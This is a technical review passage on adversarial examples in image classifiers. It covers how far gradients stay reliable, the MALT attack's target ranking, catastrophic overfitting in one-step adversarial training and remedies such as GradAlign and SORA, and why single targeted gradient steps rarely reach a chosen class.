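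The ReLU proof bounds how many units switch. Over a step of length R, a given unit switches with probability at most R√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d. This bound is about 1.3% for an ImageNet-sized input and a step of length 1. The contributions of the switching units have random signs and largely cancel. If a share s of the units switches, the gradient changes by roughly √(2s) of its length, so 1.3% gives an α of only about 0.16. In a network with 20 million units, that step could therefore cross about 250,000 breakpoints and turn the gradient only slightly.

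Bubeck and colleagues checked the theory on random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 networks of each size and 100 inputs per network. With one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output every time once the input size and the number of units were both above 50. The same happened in deeper networks at larger sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the theoretical result for one hidden layer to a wider class of activations, again with a step that becomes negligible relative to the input as the dimension grows.

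None of these experiments used a trained network. The theory also has only two labels, so an attacker who leaves one class always lands in the other. Like the linear explanation, it therefore accounts for errors in general but not for how an attacker reaches a chosen class.

### Random convolutional networks

Image classifiers are rarely fully connected. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, so their weights are far less independent than those in the two-layer model, and the earlier proofs do not carry over. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved a similar result for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For any fixed input whose values all lie between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95%.

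The proof shows that the output is at most some constant a, that the gradient's length is at least some constant C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 over that distance, so the output falls by at least 4a/3, which takes it below zero. Within that distance, α is at most 1/3 and the gradient turns by less than 20°.

The assumptions are again restrictive. The weights are random, the number of layers is fixed, and there are only two labels. The number of values the network stores at each position (its channels) must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

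"Constant length" means that the step does not grow with the size of the image, not that it is short. For three layers and the most favourable activation, the proof's constants give an upper limit of about 147,000 on the step's length, while an ImageNet-sized input with values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The real step is no doubt far shorter than the limit, but the theorem only shows how the step scales with image size and gives no useful bound on how far the gradient stays steady for an image of ordinary size.

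### Measuring gradient change in trained networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) applied the mesoscopic idea to trained classifiers in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. MALT, short for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, chooses which wrong classes an attack should aim at. It assumes that the network is almost linear over the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial examples. They call this distance "mesoscopic" and reserve "microscopic" for steps in which no ReLU unit switches.

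To test the assumption, they measured α on two adversarially trained networks, a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet and a wide residual network for CIFAR-100. For each test image, they built a perturbation whose largest change was 4 grey levels for ImageNet or 8 for CIFAR-100. They divided the perturbation into 100 equal parts and computed the gradient after each one. They also recorded how much the gradient changed over each part alone, again divided by the length of the gradient at the original image.

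They did this for a random direction, in which every value moved up or down by the full limit, and for the direction of the image's gradient. Along random directions, α stayed very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient, the change over any one part was also very small, but the changes accumulated, so α became larger and varied much more. The caption of their plot swaps the two directions, but the description in the text matches the finding of Szymkowiak and colleagues that straight-line predictions fail soonest along sensitive directions.

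The contrast is sharper than it looks in their plot, because the perturbations had different L2 lengths. Every value in the random pattern reached the limit, but in the rescaled gradient only the value with the largest derivative did. So the gradient changed more along its own direction even though that step was shorter. The small change over each part is weaker evidence of near-linearity, because a hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to an α of 1.

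According to the theory, α should shrink as the input grows. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-100 picture, but the average α was nearly the same. Melamed and colleagues count this as support for near-linearity, since α at least did not increase. The support is weak because the two networks also differ in design, training data and perturbation limit. In addition, a fixed change per value grows in length with √d, so it stays a fixed fraction of the input's length, while the theory's mesoscopic steps shrink towards zero as a fraction of that length.

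Melamed and colleagues also plotted the logits of a few images along the path to an adversarial example, beside the straight lines predicted from the original gradients. The curves closely resembled the lines, but looked less straight for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. The researchers suspect that such images cause much of the variation in α.

They also proved a version of the two-layer theory for trained networks. It assumes that all the training images lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input, and it covers only perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training images, so the component perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values, and the argument for random networks applies to it almost unchanged. The theorem therefore covers only directions in which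 training did not change the first-layer weights. Natural images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and it is an open question how well the result describes an ImageNet classifier.

### Choosing targets by distance

AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, because trying all 999 would take too long. A high logit doesn't make a class close. In a linear classifier that predicts class y, the shortest L2 distance at which class j draws level is

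(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is how fast the best direction closes it. A class whose logit is 2 behind, with a gradient difference of 0.5, is at distance 4. A class whose logit is 3 behind, with a gradient difference of 1.5, is at distance 2, so it is the better target despite its lower logit.

MALT computes this distance for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, using only gradients at the original image, and attacks the nearest nine. DeepFool uses the same formula but recalculates the distance at every step. MALT attacks each target with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

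Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on nine adversarially trained networks, five for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | Data | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, MALT | MALT's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.90% | 59.84% | 5.2 times |
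| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.88% | 58.82% | 5.2 times |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 56.56% | 56.54% | 5.0 times |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang) | CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 3.4 times |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 3.4 times |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. On the 5,000 ImageNet test images, the 0.06-point difference for Swin-L is three images. In two of the extra successes shown in the paper, the target class ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. Swin-L's robust accuracy was the same when MALT ranked all the classes instead of the top 100. On CIFAR-100, where the attack's random choices affected the outcome, Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times for each network and kept the best result.

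MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs fewer attacks. It needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727, including 5,000 for Square, an attack that makes random changes and uses no gradients. Better targeting lets MALT drop the other attacks without losing any successes.

These results are good evidence that gradients at the original image can rank nearby classes, at least in adversarially trained networks and within 4 or 8 grey levels. They are much weaker evidence that the gradient stays constant, because APGD recomputes it at every step and can correct for a turn. The ranking can stay correct despite considerable curvature if all the candidate classes are affected similarly. It fails when one class's margin curves much more than another's, as in the opening calculation, where the target seemed to be 6 units away but was out of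 reach. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a ranking with second-order terms might do better.

### Near-linearity and the ExactLine measurements

MALT's near-linearity appears to contradict *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, where the gradient along the line to an FGSM image differed from the first gradient by more than 250% on average. The random networks show that the number of linear pieces does not cause this conflict. The 250% error is harder to reconcile with near-linearity, because it appears to be an average of α along the line, and an average of 2.5 is far from linear.

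The kind of network probably explains part of the gap. Melamed and colleagues measured only adversarially trained classifiers, and adversarial training tends to make gradients steadier. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine piece counts also fit this explanation. An example on their poster has 129 pieces per unit of distance along a random direction in an ordinary network, and 38 in one trained with DiffAI, a method for provable robustness. The networks also differed in size. Sotoudeh and Thakur used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, for which the theory predicts larger values of α.

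The error Sotoudeh and Thakur measured could also come from their choice of gradient. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which contains the factor 1 − p_y and so gets longer as the correct label's probability, p_y, falls. In a linear classifier with two classes, the loss gradient keeps the same direction along a line where p_y falls from 95% to 50%, but its length grows tenfold. Its average relative difference from the first gradient is about 340%. If Sotoudeh and Thakur compared loss gradients, softmax alone could produce an error as large as theirs, even in a network with exactly linear logits. If they compared logit gradients, the error must come from units switching.

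The distances also differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed each line to an FGSM image with a different label, so every line crossed a decision boundary. Melamed and colleagues stopped at a fixed limit of 4 or 8 grey levels, where many of their images still had the correct label because the networks were robust.

A decisive comparison would measure how far the logit gradients turn, separately from how much they grow, along the same lines and over the same distances in an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same design. Neither group made this comparison or measured α at the size of the 2016 perturbations. Melamed and colleagues' perturbations changed no value by more than 8 grey levels, while the typical RMS change in the 2016 study was 23. A network could therefore be nearly linear within the limits of a robustness test and still have a gradient that is useless at the distances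 where Liu and colleagues saw it fail.

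## How training changes the reach of a gradient

The networks that Melamed and colleagues found to be nearly linear had all been adversarially trained. Such training often increases the distance over which a gradient remains a good guide. But a form that takes less compute can shorten that distance, so that the gradient fails at perturbations well below the limit used in training.

### Training on attacked images

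Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead tries to lower the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make by changing every value by at most ε:

minimise over θ: Σ max J(x + d, y; θ), with the maximum taken over all d whose entries lie between −ε and ε

Finding the exact maximum loss is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations to each update, while FGSM adds one.

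In *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), training on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8 grey levels took 69 minutes with seven-step PGD and 12 minutes with a one-step version. Under a strong PGD attack, the seven-step network correctly labelled 50.7% of the test images and the one-step network 46.1%.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the size limit if the loss gradient is constant throughout that range. One-step adversarial training therefore depends on the network staying nearly linear within the limit, but each weight update can make the network less linear.

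### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy against PGD could fall to 0% within a couple of passes through the training images. They called this catastrophic overfitting, because the network had overfitted to FGSM perturbations and lost its resistance to others. One such network still labelled 85% of unaltered images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the failure.

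Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 grey levels. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation. Accuracy under PGD then dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within one epoch, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit fell from 0.95 (an angle of about 18°) to 0.05 (about 87°).

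The parabola from the previous section shows how both accuracies can move at once. Let s be the change to each value in grey levels, along the FGSM direction, and let the loss rise by gs − ½ks². Training at s = 8 can make the full step harmless in two ways. It can flatten the loss, for example to g = 0.05 and k = 0, or it can bend it, for example to g = 1 and k = 0.25:

| Change per value, s | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
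|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss, flattened | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rise in loss, bent | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The bent loss scores better in training because training measures the loss only at s = 8. But it is far worse for anyone relying on the network, since a step half as long raises the loss by 2. Its gradient at the start is also twenty times as long, so extrapolating from it predicts a rise of 8 where the true rise is zero.

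Real networks bend in a similar way. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) took images that a network labelled correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, checked 100 points along the step, and measured the share of images that were mislabelled at one or more of those points. In one training run, this share rose at epoch 22, just as robust accuracy collapsed. At epoch 45 the share returned to zero and robust accuracy recovered. After epoch 72 the share rose again and robust accuracy collapsed for good. At the onset of one collapse, the gradients grew to about 35 times their earlier size, which also fits the bent curve in the table.

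Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks labelled 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. Their accuracy on unaltered images was only 84.5%, so the FGSM attack raised it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the resulting pattern of signs can reveal that label. Kurakin and colleagues had called this label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

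Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, deliberately caused a collapse by lengthening the training step to 14 grey levels while keeping the perturbation limit at 8. They sorted the training images by gradient length and plotted the average loss around the top and bottom tenths. The loss around the images with the longest gradients bent first, peaking in the middle of the allowed range. The loss around those with the shortest gradients was less distorted.

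The same bending puts extra decision boundaries on the line. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) plotted planes containing the FGSM direction and found a new boundary along that direction after the collapse, which made small FGSM steps more effective than large ones. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varied the step length on a collapsed network and also reversed the step. Accuracy fell sharply at 2 grey levels forward and 6 backward, but was high at 6 forward and 2 backward.

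Many images must therefore have lost their correct label and regained it farther along the same line, as the anemone fish photograph did in the 2016 study. These images did so within 6 grey levels, because training had rewarded the correct label at one distance but not at the distances before it.

### Explanations for the collapse

Wong and colleagues fixed this by moving each image to a random point within the limit before taking the FGSM step. This raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%, and to 46% when they also lengthened the step from 8 to 10 grey levels. A step of 16 brought the collapse back. They suggested that the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Without it, nearly every pixel value moves by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on smaller changes.

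Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD while forcing every value to move by exactly 8 grey levels. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety made no difference. They proposed that the random start helps because, after clipping, it makes the average perturbation shorter, typically about the length of a 7-level FGSM step. A linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a 7-level step did about as well as the random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%.

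Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but removed the clipping, which makes the perturbations longer. Robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training worked up to a limit of 11 grey levels instead of 8. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of step lengths, which prevents the network from fitting itself to one distance.

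This is compatible with the PGD experiment. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient along the way, so it can find a bend without variety, whereas a one-step attack finds the bend only if its step happens to end there.

In a very small network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the bend to a single filter, a small pattern of weights applied across the whole image. The network had one convolutional layer with four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify fine noise. Most of the units fed by this filter were off on the original image, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. The gradient at the image and the gradient nearby therefore came from largely different units, and their cosine was only 0.08. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine to 0.71. The researchers could not find an equivalent filter in deep networks.

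One-step training can also fail without a bent loss. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks on single DeepFool steps, which are only as long as they need to be under the linear approximation. These networks collapsed too, but they did so because the perturbations became too short to work, with no new boundary appearing along the step.

### Penalising a turning gradient

PGD training avoids most collapses by measuring the loss at better points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead kept the single step and added a penalty, GradAlign, for any turn in the gradient:

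Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇J(x, y), ∇J(x + η, y) ) ]

Each entry of η is random between −ε and ε. The penalty is 0 if the gradient points the same way at both places and 1 if it has turned by a right angle. The penalty ignores length, so it is still 0 if the gradient doubles in length without turning. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

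The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training and attack had the same limit, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training attack | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 16 levels, models trained with GradAlign have some robustness, while those trained without it have none. With two-step PGD, GradAlign raises robust accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%. This is good evidence that the turning gradient helps cause the collapse. The GradAlign penalty doesn't improve robustness when there is no collapse to prevent. On ImageNet with a limit of 4 levels, robust accuracy was 30.6% without it and 30.5% with it.

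A faster remedy is to look for the bend directly. Kim and colleagues computed the FGSM direction once, tested a few evenly spaced points along it, and trained on the nearest one that the network misclassified. Testing a point requires no gradient. With three points, training took 3.9 hours and gave a robust accuracy of 33.9%, compared with 13.6 hours and 31.7% for GradAlign and 11.1 hours and 40.5% for seven-step PGD. These accuracies are all well below those in the table, perhaps because they trained for 200 epochs instead of 30. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw robustness decline slightly with longer training.

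The choice of point for each image mattered. When Kim and colleagues gave every image the same step length, equal to the average length their method was using at that stage of training, the network still collapsed. Huang and colleagues also set the step separately for each image, making it shorter where the gradient had been long. Their average step was 10.8 grey levels, longer than the 8-level limit, and the network did not collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead encourages the loss to be locally linear, and its plots also show no vulnerable stretch before the full step.

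### PertAlign and the second-order step

GradAlign compares gradients in a random direction, but a gradient usually turns soonest in the direction of attack. In 2026 Teymourian and colleagues introduced a measure, PertAlign, that uses the attack direction:

PertAlign = cos( ∇J(x′, y), ∇J(x′ + d, y) )

Here x′ is the image after a random start and d is the attack step. One-step training already computes the gradient at x′ to make the attack. It also computes derivatives at x′ + d to update the weights, and extending that calculation back to the pixels takes almost no extra compute. PertAlign is a monitor, so unlike GradAlign it doesn't influence the weights.

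For a short step of size α, the gradient changes by roughly αHv, where v is the direction of the step and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The part of this change that lies along the original gradient only makes it longer or shorter. The part at right angles turns it, which gives

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α² · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖∇J‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to the gradient. Doubling a short step therefore quadruples the loss of alignment. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign's cosine began to fall at the same time, but it requires an extra gradient.

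Teymourian and colleagues' training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to estimate where the loss peaks. Suppose the slope along the FGSM direction is S₀ at the start and S₁ after a step of size α. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − S₁/S₀)

This is the peak g/k from the earlier parabola, with k estimated from two slopes. If the slope after 4 grey levels is 60% of its starting value, the estimated peak is at 10 grey levels. If the slope has not fallen, the parabola has no peak ahead, and SORA takes its longest allowed step.

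The working version only approximates the formula. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of about 5 grey levels and uses a running average of S₁/S₀ from earlier batches. It also caps α* at twice the limit, then draws each value's step at random between 0 and α*. With these settings and a limit of 8 grey levels, SORA shortens the step only when the average slope falls below about 68% of its starting value.

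On CIFAR-10 that almost never happened after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate can't have contributed much there, and SORA was in effect one-step training with random step lengths. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, the step length changed throughout training, and SORA's advantage was much larger. Its network labelled 35.5% of the images correctly under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 grey levels, while the two strongest competing one-step methods in the main comparison both scored 1.9%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.6%, and the same two methods scored 15.5% and 17.2%.

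On PathMNIST, removing the estimated step length from SORA cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw only lowered it to 45.4%. So varying the step length, which Teymourian and colleagues emphasise, did very little on the dataset where SORA helped most. The competing methods used the settings recommended in their own papers, which may not suit medical images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both medical images and the standard datasets.

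### Steady gradients and robustness

Gradient steadiness is not a measure of robustness, even though these remedies protect a network by keeping its gradient steady. A linear classifier has the same logit gradients at every input, yet one FGSM step can still make it misclassify.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, by contrast, describes a robust network whose gradient turns quickly. The study trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. Two of the networks had PGD training, with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 and 51 grey levels. For each network, the study recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images that the network labelled correctly, and computed the cosine between the gradients at successive steps.

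| Training limit | Cosine at first step | Accuracy, attack limit 0.1 | Accuracy, attack limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The cosines correspond to turns of about 41° and 79° in a single step of roughly 6 grey levels. The network whose gradient turned more was also more robust, by 60 percentage points at the larger limit. That comparison is a little unfair, because the cosines come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally accurate. But the cosine is still a poor proxy for robustness, since it differed greatly between the networks even at that limit.

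A possible reason is that cosine similarity does not depend on the gradients' lengths. Where the loss is almost flat, the gradient is short, and a tiny change in slope can change its direction a lot without changing any score much. The study suggests that training at the wider limit had flattened the loss. Recording the gradients' lengths would test this explanation. The result comes from a single dataset and a network with only two convolutional layers, so the size of the gap may not be the same in large classifiers.

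When the gradient is steady, an attacker gains little by taking many steps instead of one. Whether either attack succeeds depends on how steep the loss is and how far the other classes' scores start below the predicted class's score.

### Straighter paths inside robust networks

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured straightness inside networks instead of in their loss. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, they showed networks short videos and recorded each frame's embedding, which the final layer uses to compute the logits. They defined curvature as the average angle between successive frame-to-frame changes in the embedding, which is different from the second derivative of a score.

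In ordinary image classifiers, a video's path through the embedding space was more curved than its path through pixel space. Adversarially trained classifiers always had straighter embedding paths than their ordinary counterparts, and for most of them the embedding path was also straighter than the pixel path. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the videos more also tended to withstand attacks better. Networks built to resist other problems, such as blurred or noisy pictures, did not straighten the videos in this way.

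If an embedding moved in a single direction, every logit would be a linear function of the distance moved, and each class could have the highest logit on at most one interval. A straighter path should therefore make it less likely that a class disappears and returns. Harrington and colleagues found that the correct label's probability varied less between video frames in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one. However, videos follow natural changes in a scene, while a perturbation line changes an image in a way no camera would, so it is unclear whether robust networks straighten the embedding's path as much along such a line.

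### Perturbations that look like another class

Adversarial training also changes what a large perturbation looks like. Tsipras and colleagues showed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) by following the loss gradient step by step, far beyond the limit used in training. The result looked like the original picture covered in noise when the network was an ordinary one, but often looked like a member of another class when the network was robust.

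They then mixed the original and final pictures in varying proportions, which amounts to moving along the straight line between them. The mixed pictures changed gradually from one class to the other. So a straight line can lead to a convincing example of another class, but finding the end of that line required computing many gradients.

Santurkar and colleagues used this effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from a blurry random image and took repeated gradient steps to raise the target class's score until an object of that class appeared. The same procedure could fill in missing parts of a photograph.

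The training objective may explain why this works. An ordinary classifier can rely on any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that an attacker can reverse by changing pixels by a few grey levels. In adversarial training, relying on such patterns increases the loss, because the attack reverses them in every batch. The classifier is left with patterns that take a large change to create or remove, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur, and these are also the ones people notice. A gradient based on these patterns adds visible features of the target.

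The resemblance has limits. Reznik and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorisation, so a robust classifier may assign a picture to a class that a person would not. The effect also depends on taking many steps, because the first gradient only indicates how to change the original picture. Once a dog's ear has been drawn, the pixels around it may need different changes.

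## Why one long step toward a target class usually misses

A targeted attack that repeatedly recomputes the gradient can succeed where a single step almost always fails. Liu and colleagues attacked each of their 100 images with one fast gradient step toward the target and, separately, with their 100-step iterative search. On each of the five networks, the single step produced the target label for one image, while the search produced it for all 100. The average RMS change was almost the same, at 23.6 to 24.0 grey levels for the step and 22.9 to 23.6 for the search.

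An untargeted step of about this size removes the correct label at least 95% of the time, so leaving a class is much easier than reaching a chosen one. The targeted gradient gave no clear advantage even on the network it came from. The other four networks gave the target label to between 0% and 2% of the same altered images.

Liu and colleagues report that most images made with a single step never got the target label, however large the distortion. When they computed the step from several networks, the success rate was 0% to 1% with an RMS change of about 31. An iterative search on a single network reached its target 97% to 99% of the time with a change of that size.

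Carlini and Wagner tested step length more directly. For each image, they searched over step sizes for the sign version of the attack and counted a success if any size produced the target. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a single step reached a random target for 2% of the images and the hardest of 100 sampled targets for none. Repeated small sign steps succeeded for 99% and 98% of the images, respectively. The few single steps that worked needed changes of about 16 grey levels per value on average, compared with about 2.5 for the repeated steps.

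*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats it as a warning sign when an attack does not become more successful as its distortion limit rises. A good iterative attack should improve, because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. A one-step attack has no such guarantee, because it tries only the point at the end of its step and none of the smaller perturbations along the way.

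### Few labels on one line

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the one-step attack searching only a single line, which probably passes through few labels. Their evidence is the plane through the anemone fish photograph, where VGG-16 and ResNet-152 each gave 10 different labels, ResNet-50 gave 9, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet gave 21 each. That is at most 2.1% of the 1,000 labels, and a line in the plane cannot contain more labels than the plane does. If a target were no more likely than any other wrong label to appear on that line, it would be missing at least 98% of the time.

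This matches the success rates well but only partly explains them. The plane comes from one image, and its gradient axis is VGG-16's untargeted gradient, which leads away from the correct label but not toward any particular class. A targeted attack follows a different line for each target, chosen because it initially raises that target's score, and nobody counted the labels along those lines.

If an iterative attack succeeds, the straight line from the original image to the attack's final image reaches the target class. Carlini and Wagner moved along such lines for 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But the first gradient usually points along a different line.

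A long step can miss the target class because another class's logit rises faster than the target's or because the logit gradients change direction along the way. Clipping the pixels can also bend the path at large distances.

### A competitor that gains faster

In the earlier linear example, a third class overtook the target along the first gradient. A simpler one shows step by step how recomputing the gradient gets around this. It has two inputs, x and y, and three logits:

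- source: 1
- target: x
- competitor: 2x + y

At the origin, the source's logit is 1 and the other two are 0. The target's margin over the source is x − 1, so its gradient is (1, 0). Along that direction, the target's logit is x and the competitor's is 2x, so the competitor stays ahead of the target at every distance, and the gap grows as the step gets longer.

Once the competitor leads, the target's margin is x − (2x + y), and its gradient is (−1, −1). The table shows the steps of an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each one and treats the source as the leading rival when the source and competitor tie.

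| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, −2) | (1, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Source logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target logit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Competitor logit | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The target wins after eight steps. Each step along (1, 0) raises the competitor's logit by 2, and each step along (−1, −1) lowers it by 3. The first five steps, three of the first kind and two of the second, therefore leave the competitor's logit unchanged and raise the target's by 1. They lead to (1, −2), where the target ties with the source. At (2, −4), twice as far in the same direction, the logits are 2 for the target, 1 for the source and 0 for the competitor.

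The straight line through (1, −2) reaches the target, although neither gradient points along it. The attacker finds this line by alternating between the two gradients. The logits have no curvature here, so recomputing the gradient helps only because the class the target has to beat changes along the way.

An ImageNet network has 998 classes besides the original that can compete with the target, and a long step has to leave the target ahead of all of them. A single step does better with fewer classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack reached a random target for 42% and 51% of the images. For the hardest target, the rates were 0% and 1%. The datasets and networks differ in other ways, but competition between classes would produce this pattern.

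In a real network, the logit gradients also change direction along the step, and the target logit can peak before it becomes the largest. Plotting the logits along the failed targeted steps would help separate the two effects, but neither study did this.

### How clipping bends a long step

In a fast gradient step, the input values with the largest derivatives change fastest, so clipping tends to stop them first. These values were also contributing most to moving the input toward the target class.

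Suppose two values both start at 195, and the target's margin rises by 3 for each grey level added to the first and by 1 for each level added to the second. The step moves them in the same 3:1 ratio, so when the first has risen by 60 to the maximum of 255, the second has risen by 20 and the margin has gained 200. After that, only the second value can rise, and the margin gains 1 for each level it moves, down from 10. A competitor whose logit depends mostly on the second value keeps gaining at nearly its old rate and may overtake the target.

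Because pixel values are clipped to the range 0 to 255, a long enough step moves every value with a non-zero derivative to 0 or 255. All longer steps give exactly the same picture, so they cannot reach a new label. The sign version of the attack ends at the same picture.

Clipping was probably a minor cause of the misses at the perturbation sizes used in 2016. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels, the measured RMS change was 23.6, about 6% smaller, presumably because of clipping. A gradient step may lose more because it concentrates the change in fewer values. But Carlini and Wagner's iterative attacks reached nearly every target while keeping pixels within the same range.

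Clipping can trap an iterative attack if the attacker builds it into the score being optimised. Carlini and Wagner point out that once a pixel value is far above its limit, the score's derivative with respect to that value is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that lowering it would help. They avoided this by writing each pixel as a smooth function of a new variable, which can take any value while the pixel stays in range.

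### Why iterative attacks can still stall

Steps that are too long can keep an iterative attack from ever reaching its target. Return to the three-class example, but let neither x nor y go beyond ±1.5. The target still wins in a small area, which includes (1.25, −1.5). With the same step size as before, the attack enters a loop:

1. At (0.5, −1.5) the source leads, so the attack adds 1 to x and arrives at (1.5, −1.5).
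2. There the competitor is the leading rival, tied with the target, so the attack subtracts 1 from both values. Clipping returns y to −1.5, which puts the attack back at (0.5, −1.5).

It repeats these moves forever. With steps a quarter as long, it lands on (1.25, −1.5) and succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, recommend starting with long steps, then dividing the step length by ten halfway through the attack and again three quarters of the way through. They found that the usual setup, sign steps of a fixed length with cross-entropy loss, was not the best for any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year.

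Using only the signs of the gradient adds another error, because it changes the direction of the step. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) give the example of a gradient with entries 0.5 and 0.1, where the sign step moves both values equally and so points 33.7° away from the gradient. They argue that such errors can make an iterative attack oscillate around the best point. When they replaced the signs with a rescaled gradient in one iterative attack, its targeted success rate on the networks under attack rose by 3.7 percentage points on average.

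In a linear classifier, the target's margin is concave, so a targeted attack with small enough steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. An untargeted attack can get stuck because it succeeds if any wrong class outscores the correct one, and each wrong class may have its own local maximum. Gowal and colleagues showed this with random linear classifiers that had one input and three classes. With two random starts, ordinary PGD found a wrong label in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, while targeting each wrong class separately found one in every case.

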